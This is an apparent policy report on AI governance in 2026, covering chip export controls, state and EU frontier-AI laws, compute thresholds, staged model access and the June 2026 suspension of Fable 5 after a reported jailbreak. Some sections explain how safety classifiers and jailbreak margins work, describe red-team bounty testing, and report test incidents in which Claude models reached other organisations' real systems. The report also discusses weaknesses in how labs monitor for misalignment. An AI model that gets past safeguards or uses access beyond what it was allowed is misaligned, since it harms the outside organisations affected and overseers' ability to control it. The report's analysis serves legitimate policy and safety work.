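| Location checks on exported chips | Bill in Congress |
| Ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to China | Bill in Congress |
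| General identity checks on foreign customers of US cloud companies | Proposed regulation |

Congress may soon change part of this. On 8 December, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes three chip measures, and the House could vote on it within days (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The bureau already refuses those sales by default, so a statute would mainly prevent the administration from relaxing the policy on its own, as it did for the H200.

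### Whether a lead makes anyone safer

Keeping the United States ahead of China is a different aim from preventing a catastrophe. The January rule cites "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority". Its conditions protect American buyers and limit China's share of the chips, but none concerns how carefully the buyer tests its models. American laboratories don't face these restrictions at all.

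A national lead could still make the world safer. A developer whose nearest rival is a year behind can spend six months testing a dangerous model without losing its lead. But export controls don't require the developer to use its lead this way, and American companies also compete with one another. Even if every Chinese company is far behind, OpenAI may feel unable to wait because Anthropic or Google could overtake it.

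Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that racing is itself a major source of danger. The rival might win, either side might start a war because it fears that the other is about to gain a decisive advantage, or both might neglect safety and lose control of their systems. The three authors don't think China yet appears set on racing to superintelligence, so they want Washington to avoid provoking a race. Chip controls could provoke one if Chinese leaders see them as an attempt to secure permanent American dominance.

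It is hard to tell how much the controls have done so. China was spending heavily on its own chip industry long before the United States introduced its broad controls in October 2022, and would probably have continued without them. The controls also haven't prevented all cooperation. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen days after the Commerce Department announced the November rule. That is some evidence against the strongest version of the worry, although talks can continue while both sides speed up.

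Critics also argue that scarcity has pushed Chinese companies to build efficient models and publish their weights, which spreads dangerous capabilities further. Their best example is DeepSeek, which reported in December 2024 that it trained its V3 model on only 2,048 Nvidia H800s, chips designed to comply with the original controls. Publishing weights also suits a company with too few chips to serve many customers. But every developer has reasons to save computing power, and a more efficient company can still do more with more chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not a lack of money. We can't observe what DeepSeek would have built or published without the embargo.

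A seven-to-one advantage in chips has not produced a similarly large delay in the spread of AI capabilities. The best open-weight model, which is Chinese, was only two to three months behind the frontier in late 2026. Distillation may explain part of why the gap is so small, since it lets a developer benefit from computing power that a competitor has already used.

The controls affect some routes to catastrophe much more than others. They do little against a terrorist who needs only one copy of a model that is already free to download. They should do more to limit a government that wants to run millions of copies for surveillance or cyberattacks, because each copy uses computing power for as long as it runs. They can also lower the risk of people losing control of an AI system by reducing the number of very large training runs in China, but most of the world's AI computing power is in the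 United States, where only domestic rules or the developers' own restraint can slow a dangerous project.

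## National, state and EU laws on frontier AI developers

Congress has not passed a comprehensive law on frontier AI, so the main binding rules for American developers come from two states and the EU. These rules mostly require companies to explain how they manage risk and to report when something goes wrong.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2024, and a California Assembly analysis calls SB 53 "very light-touch" by comparison.

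California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, and the total includes any later fine-tuning by the developer. If an H200 chip does about 400 trillion useful operations a second during training, roughly 32,000 of them would reach the threshold in three months.

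Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it tests for dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them and how it protects its model weights. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

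A large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, and of how far outside evaluators took part, by the day it releases a new frontier model. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish a basic report on the model and its intended uses. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

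All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They may not punish employees who work on safety risks for telling the authorities or their managers about a serious danger. If such an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. Employees who do not work on safety risks have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

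New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. The original version covered models that had used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million in computing. The final version instead adopts California's definition of a covered model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Revenue now determines which developers count as large, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, and Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* puts the threshold at $500 million.

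New York is stricter than California in some ways. It gives developers 72 hours, rather than 15 days, to report an incident. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to administer the law (Davis Polk, *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*). That regulator has broad power to write rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026), so it can fill in details without another statute.

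### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets duties for all providers of general-purpose models, such as documenting the model and summarising its training data. It has separate rules for high-risk uses and for marking AI-generated content. The duties most relevant to catastrophes apply to models with "systemic risk". Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations are presumed to be in this category. The European Commission can also add a model trained with less computation if it is capable enough, and a provider can argue that its model doesn't belong in the category.

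A provider, whatever its revenue, must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has met or will meet the threshold. It must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce any systemic risks, secure the weights and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

The code of practice turns these duties into specific steps. Signatories report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). A company can decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025, but it must show that it meets the Act's duties some other way.

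| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁵ operations, or chosen by the Commission |
| Revenue threshold for main duties | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours | No undue delay; two days for the worst cases under the code |
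| Whistleblowers | Special protection for safety staff | General state labour law | EU whistleblower directive |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

The New York penalties are the ones Hochul's office announced when she signed the act. For models already on the market in August 2025, providers have until August 2027 to comply with the EU rules.

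### How the duties could change what developers do

A duty to disclose can turn a voluntary promise into a binding one. Suppose a company promises in its framework not to release a model that could help a novice make a pathogen until the model's safeguards pass certain tests. Before SB 53, the company could drop that promise when a competitor overtook it. Now a large developer can be fined for breaking its framework, and it must publicly explain why if it weakens the framework.

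Companies still write their own safety commitments, which gives them a reason to promise little. SB 53 specifies which subjects a developer's framework must cover but sets no minimum level of safety. Existing frameworks also have gaps that publishing them doesn't fill. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds that the frameworks concentrate on prevention and include little about how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would respond together if prevention failed.

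California's $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that the state counts as large, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. The EU's maximum fine for a company with a turnover of $50 billion would be $1.5 billion. California's law therefore probably has to rely more on embarrassment, and on the reactions of customers, investors and staff, than on the fine.

Incident reports let regulators notice patterns that no single company can see, and they may prompt other developers to check their own systems. But developers only have to report events that fit the legal definition of an incident. California's definition covers a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

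Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' real systems. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, and nobody appears to have been hurt. SB 53 would therefore probably not have required a report on any of the four, although a regulator would want to know about such near misses.

Outside testing addresses a conflict of interest, since the company that wants to release a model also judges whether it is safe. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its approach to outside evaluators but doesn't require it to hire any. The EU code commits signatories to independent evaluation in most cases. Evaluators also need something definite to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that companies don't yet make structured claims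 about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control.

Unlike these duties, liability mainly applies after harm has occurred. A victim sues the developer for compensation, and the prospect of paying gives the developer a reason to take care. No regulator has to choose a threshold or understand the technology in advance, and a developer can be sued over a small model as easily as a large one. SB 53 creates no right for victims to sue, but it leaves existing law on negligence and defective products in place. The revised EU directive on product liability treats software as a product and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026.

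Lawsuits are a poor deterrent to the largest harms. If a company worth $50 billion causes $1 trillion of damage, it can pay at most 5% of the cost, so it has too little reason to prevent the damage. Victims must also show that the company's model caused their loss, which is hard if an attacker used several models or an altered copy of one.

### What a threshold of 10²⁶ misses

Computing power appeals to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training starts and because it used to track capability fairly well. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defended its use but urged regulators to update thresholds and combine them with other metrics. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains why the link between computing power and capability has weakened. When the EU drafted its AI Act, 90–99% of a model's training computation went into pre-training, the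 first stage, in which it learns from a huge body of text. Developers now gain much of their progress from later stages and from data that other models generate.

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations, including some that advanced the frontier. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses how developers could slow down together, but this disclosure matters at least as much for SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

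A company becomes a frontier developer under SB 53 by training a single model above the threshold, and Anthropic may well have done so. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models exceeding 10²⁶. If they do, Anthropic still has to publish a framework, but the framework, release reports, incident reports and internal-use summaries need only cover models above the threshold. Anthropic could release a very capable model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations without having to cover it in any of these documents. The whistleblower rules are broader and protect safety staff at a frontier developer who warn about any of its general-purpose models.

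A company that never crosses the threshold has none of these duties. According to Jiqizhixin's *Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curves* (2026, in Chinese), Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without crossing the threshold, even if it put no limits on its own research.

Efficiency gains make the problem worse each year. If a dangerous capability takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations today and training becomes three times as efficient every year, developers could build it with 10²⁶ operations within a year and stay outside the state laws. After a little over three years, they could also stay below the EU's threshold.

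A fixed compute threshold can also cover too many models. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ training operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10²⁶. Many of those models would be well behind the frontier by then. Kumar and Manning found that a threshold set relative to the largest training run so far would cover a steadier number of models each year. It would still miss an unusually efficient model.

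Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers. According to ITHome's *Anthropic says most of this year's Claude models used under 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026, in Chinese), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, had fallen outside the rules because they relied on 10²⁶ alone. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. That makes the proposal look less self-serving, but outsiders can't check the comparison because developers keep their figures secret.

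Lawmakers could measure capability more directly, but every measure has problems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers set common limits based on pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. According to Jiqizhixin, Kaplan objected that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss could have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Developers could also make their loss look worse at almost no commercial cost. To score worse on a capability index, they would have to sell a worse product or cheat on the tests.

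California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must consider whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered. The department can't change the threshold, which would take a new law, whereas the European Commission can adjust its own threshold without one.

### Foreign, open-weight and internal models

SB 53's definition of a developer doesn't mention where the company is, and the RAISE Act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, so in principle both laws apply to a Chinese company that offers a large enough model to Americans. But it would be hard to collect a fine from a company with no American staff or assets. Many foreign start-ups also earn less than $500 million a year. The EU requires foreign providers to appoint a representative in Europe, which gives regulators someone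 to contact but doesn't make an unwilling company pay.

Zhang and colleagues explain that China requires providers of public chatbots that could influence public opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. The tests cover 31 kinds of risk but focus on content and ordinary security rather than catastrophes. In December 2024, seventeen leading Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also voluntarily committed to test their models for safety before making them public.

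Publishing a model's weights counts as deploying it under SB 53, so the developer must make the same reports as if it sold access. The law doesn't stop a developer from publishing weights that it has described as dangerous. After publication, the developer may never learn of an incident, because it can't see what people do with their copies. Someone who removes the safeguards from a published model doesn't count as a frontier developer unless they used more than 10²⁶ computing operations of their own. The EU exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, but not if they pose systemic risk.

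Models that a company uses only internally can be more capable than any it sells. Jiqizhixin reports that Anthropic's best internal model in November 2026 scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best released model. SB 53 covers internal models above the threshold through the framework and the confidential summaries. But the state receives only a summary, and the law gives it no power to test the model.

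EU law is less clear about incidents during testing. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before the company puts it on the market, and The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) says some lawyers think this puts the 2026 test incidents beyond the Act's reach. That argument is strongest for unreleased models, such as the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 involved in one of the four Anthropic incidents, and weaker for models already on sale.

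The exclusion also has an exception for "testing in real world conditions". The Commission could argue that this exception covers a test that reached other companies' systems. The developers could reply that the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, whereas these models reached the internet by mistake. If the developers are right, a model could do serious damage during development without its developer breaching the Act's rules on systemic risk.

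### Evidence that the laws are working

None of these laws has been in force long enough to show an effect on harm. California will publish its first anonymised summary of incident reports in January 2027 at the earliest. Changes in behaviour are also hard to attribute to the laws, because the main developers published safety frameworks before SB 53 required them.

Reviews by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, show some of what outside scrutiny can achieve. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called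 the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

The review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. Even so, Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples missing from the public version that made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Such gaps between internal and public reports are a problem for laws based on disclosure, since SB 53 also lets companies redact trade secrets and security information, provided they describe the redactions as far as they safely can.

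METR's other reviews had similar difficulties. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from AI that automates research. In November, after reviewing the same section of the August report, METR agreed that the risk had been low in July but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic gave METR much more access for a related study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but then redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it made the redactions to avoid helping other developers.

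The EU has barely begun to enforce its rules. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The questions show that the EU can get foreign companies' attention, but not yet that it has led them to build safer models.

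With so little direct evidence, expert judgement is one of the few ways to compare different laws. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, surveyed 24 US-based experts using the Delphi method. In this method, a panel answers the same questions over several rounds. Members usually see a summary of the group's answers between rounds so that they can reconsider their own. Over three rounds in January and February 2025, the panel rated 11 categories of measures.

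| Panel's view | Measures |
|---|---|
| Most promising | Incentives to find and disclose risks; voluntary safety standards |
| Uncertain | Most of the other categories |
| Least promising | Mandatory audits; government restrictions on who may develop or use AI; mandatory safety standards |

The panel was not very optimistic about any category, and it became more sceptical about the feasibility of most of them as the rounds went on. It also thought comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years.

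This ranking is a weak guide to which laws would prevent the most harm. The experts judged feasibility as well as desirability, so mandatory audits may have scored badly partly because Congress seemed unlikely to require them. The panel was also small, with 24 experts. They answered before California passed SB 53 and before AI systems broke into real companies during tests, and might rate strict rules more highly now.

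### Federal pre-emption and the bills in Congress

Congress could override both state laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The order can lead to lawsuits, but Zhang and colleagues note that overriding state laws like these generally takes an act of Congress. SB 53 already provides that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

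The three main proposals in Congress in early December 2026 would leave stronger state laws in place, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.

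The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start, which is several times longer than the lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones.

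The argument for letting government block models is that disclosure can't stop a reckless release. Under SB 53, a company could publish an honest account of a dangerous model and release the model the same day. If it published the weights, nobody could recall them, and a fine or lawsuit would come too late. A blocking power would also help a company that would rather wait but fears that its competitors won't. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for government power to stop risky training.

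David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). An approval process could protect established companies by keeping out new ones that can't afford it. Officials could also abuse their power by blocking a model for political reasons or favouring a friendly company. Even honest officials would have to rely on the immature tests that Cotra describes, and wrongly refusing a model could keep it from defenders who need it to repair software.

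A requirement for approval before release would also not cover a model that the company never releases. It might encourage companies to keep their best models internal for longer, where fewer outsiders can examine them. To reduce the risk of losing control of such a model, a government would need the power to inspect it, and to halt its training or internal use, before the company applied to release it.

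## Restricting who can use a dangerous model

A company with a dangerous model can release it first to vetted users and later, or with more safeguards, to the public. This approach, called staged access, is meant to let people who defend computer systems use a new capability before most attackers can.

### One model, two releases

In April 2026 Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, roughly 50 organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing. By June the programme had 150 partners, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners. Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, says they are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

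When a Fable 5 user asks about cybersecurity or most of biology and chemistry, or makes a request that looks like an attempt at distillation, the safeguards have a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead, and the user is told. Mythos 5 gives the vetted defenders the full model's help with cybersecurity. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biology researchers.

| Version | Users | Cybersecurity safeguards | Biology and chemistry safeguards |
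|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Public | On | On |
| Mythos 5 | Glasswing partners | Lifted | On |
| Biology programme (planned in June) | Selected researchers | On | Lifted |

The biology safeguards are broad because useful and dangerous questions are hard to separate. In one test, Anthropic asked its models to predict how genetic changes would affect the way a virus used in gene therapy assembles its outer shell. The new model beat specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained it for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

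Anthropic also keeps everything users send to these models, including traffic from business customers, for 30 days. This helps it spot attacks spread over many requests, each of which looks innocent on its own.

Someone at a vetted partner organisation could still misuse the model, or a criminal could steal an employee's login. Each new partner adds a defender but also another place where this could happen.

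### How a safety classifier works

Anthropic trains Fable 5 to decline dangerous requests and also relies on safety classifiers. These are smaller AI models that check conversations as they happen and stop the main model from responding if a request or answer looks dangerous.

Restricting use is difficult because attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing. A hospital's security team and a criminal gang might both want a list of the weaknesses in the same program. A typical classifier scores each request by how dangerous it looks, and the developer sets the score at which the system blocks a request. A wider safety margin means blocking at a lower score.

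Suppose users send a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. With made-up numbers, the results might look like this:

| Safety margin | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 900 | 5,000 |
| Medium | 980 | 40,000 |
| Wide | 998 | 200,000 |

Widening the margin from narrow to medium blocks about 440 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one, and widening it from medium to wide blocks almost 9,000. The number rises because the classifier has already caught the obvious cases, and the remaining harmful requests look much like ordinary ones.

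A wide margin also makes it harder to jailbreak the system, that is, to get past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a minor jailbreak unlocks only requests within the margin, which are probably harmless. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a class of them. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much wider margin than any earlier model, though it says the safeguards activate in fewer than 5% of sessions.

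Before the launch, outsiders who were offered a reward spent more than 1,000 hours trying to break the safeguards and found no universal jailbreak. AISI made some progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic expects somebody to succeed eventually, so it tries to make jailbreaks slow and expensive enough that it can catch the people using them.

### The federal early-access framework

On 2 June, a week before the launch, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gives the US government a role in staged access. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several agencies to develop a classified benchmark for measuring how good AI models are at advanced cyber tasks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier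 model".

A developer can ask the government whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The public release comes after that. Participation is voluntary, and the order says that nothing in this part authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

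The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The framework may also do little about models that companies use internally, since Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible.

Outsiders can't check much of this because the White House has shared the details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (August 2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was unclear which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

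The government has some reason to keep the benchmark secret, since developers could tune their models to a public test. It has less reason to hide how it picks trusted partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the government has published no criteria for choosing them, and that the NSA both sets the standard for models and decides which ones meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on the developers for money, also assess the models. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that the White House largely left open-source developers out of its preview of the framework.

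### The June 2026 shutdown

Officials told Anthropic that its June launch would be the first test of the order, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic gave the government an early look at the model and released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about this (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

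On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The department can send this kind of letter, called an "is informed" letter, privately to a single company, and it takes effect immediately.

Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

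On 26 June a second letter allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fable 5 remained unavailable. The same day, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its new GPT-5.6 models only to a limited group of vetted organisations. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it did not think this should become "the long-term default".

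The Commerce Department lifted its controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, which it says is more than 99% effective at blocking the technique Amazon reported. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming.

### How dangerous the flaw was

The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked Mythos 5's full cyber abilities. A senior White House official called the controls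 "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything, and that officials asked it to take down Fable 5 within 90 minutes without giving details of the problem. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had seen only a narrow jailbreak that exposed a few minor flaws.

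Anthropic later tested weaker models on the examples in Amazon's report. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same software flaws. Amazon had also got Fable 5 to show how an attacker could exploit one of the flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including its much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

If those results are right, the shutdown did little to keep these abilities from attackers, who could use another model. But Anthropic was testing its own product and had a strong interest in finding the flaw minor. Its tests also covered only what Amazon demonstrated, and a more determined attacker might have taken the technique further.

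The government has published no technical evidence that would settle the matter. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July that the decision followed the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, was responsible for the analysis. Anthropic says CAISI has since tested both the old and new safeguards and agrees that they are extremely strong. That makes the government's account harder to believe, though CAISI has not published its results.

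The decision to restrict Mythos 5 is also hard to explain. The reported jailbreak affected Fable 5, while Mythos 5 was already limited to vetted partners and had fewer cyber safeguards by design. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, argues that the shutdown hurt cyber defenders. The damage was probably limited, because the order did not affect Anthropic's other models and the partners could presumably return to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic describes as nearly as strong.

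Some observers suspected a political motive, because Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other companies' models with comparable cyber abilities. Rasser thinks the process was inadequate even if the government was right about the flaw, because no independent party had a chance to check Amazon's claim or Anthropic's reply.

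### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Export controls normally apply to things that leave the country. When someone in Canada uses Fable 5, the model's weights stay on the company's servers and only the messages cross the border. The Commerce Department treated this as an export anyway. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), this contradicted its own export bureau's long-standing view that using cloud software remotely was not an export.

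The letter also covered foreigners inside the United States. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But the rule applies only if the company "releases" the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a chat with a model probably doesn't count as a release, since the user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code.

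The government could reply that users can copy much of a model's ability through distillation. The Harvard essay compares this to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from object code to source code, but the deemed-export rule still excludes object code. By the same logic, the fact that a model can be distilled should not make every use of it count as a release.

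Another argument is that some of the model's answers could be controlled technology even if the model itself isn't. Export rules define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, which could include instructions for a cyberweapon. Rozenshtein finds this plausible, but it does not easily justify banning all foreign use, because most of what the models produce has nothing to do with weapons. The government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to separate the dangerous answers from the rest.

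The letter's stated legal grounds don't fit well either. One was a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia, yet the letter applied to foreigners from every country. The other was a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. That suggests its supporters thought the existing law did not go far enough.

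No court has settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order cancelled (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

As of early December 2026, the Commerce Department does not appear to have used this power against another hosted model, although a private letter could have gone unreported. Its November rule on remote access dealt with chips in data centres. But the threat remains. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the voluntary process. He also said that such letters don't need formal approval from the other departments that review export licences.

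The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* therefore calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. That seems broadly right for a company that depends on foreign customers. Cooperating also does not guarantee that a company will avoid the controls, since Anthropic had already given the government early access when the letter arrived.

### Restriction or resilience

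The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan set out the general case against restriction in an essay written for the Knight First Amendment Institute before the June order. They call a government measure "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on harms that have not yet happened, burdens people not responsible for them, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They think the more extraordinary a measure is, the stronger its justification should be.

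The June shutdown had all three. The government has not pointed to any attack carried out with Fable 5. The order hurt Anthropic's customers, including businesses abroad that suddenly lost a tool they relied on. And it came as a private letter to one company.

Kapoor and Narayanan also think that restrictions on AI are brittle. Controls on nuclear weapons can work because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to produce. They argue that AI has no equivalent because the basic techniques are well known and competitors catch up within months. A government that wanted to keep dangerous capabilities scarce would have to keep adding restrictions, perhaps on open-weight models and even on where researchers can travel.

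This contrast is too strong, because chips are a physical bottleneck for training, as the export controls show. It holds better for existing models, which anyone with the weights can copy.

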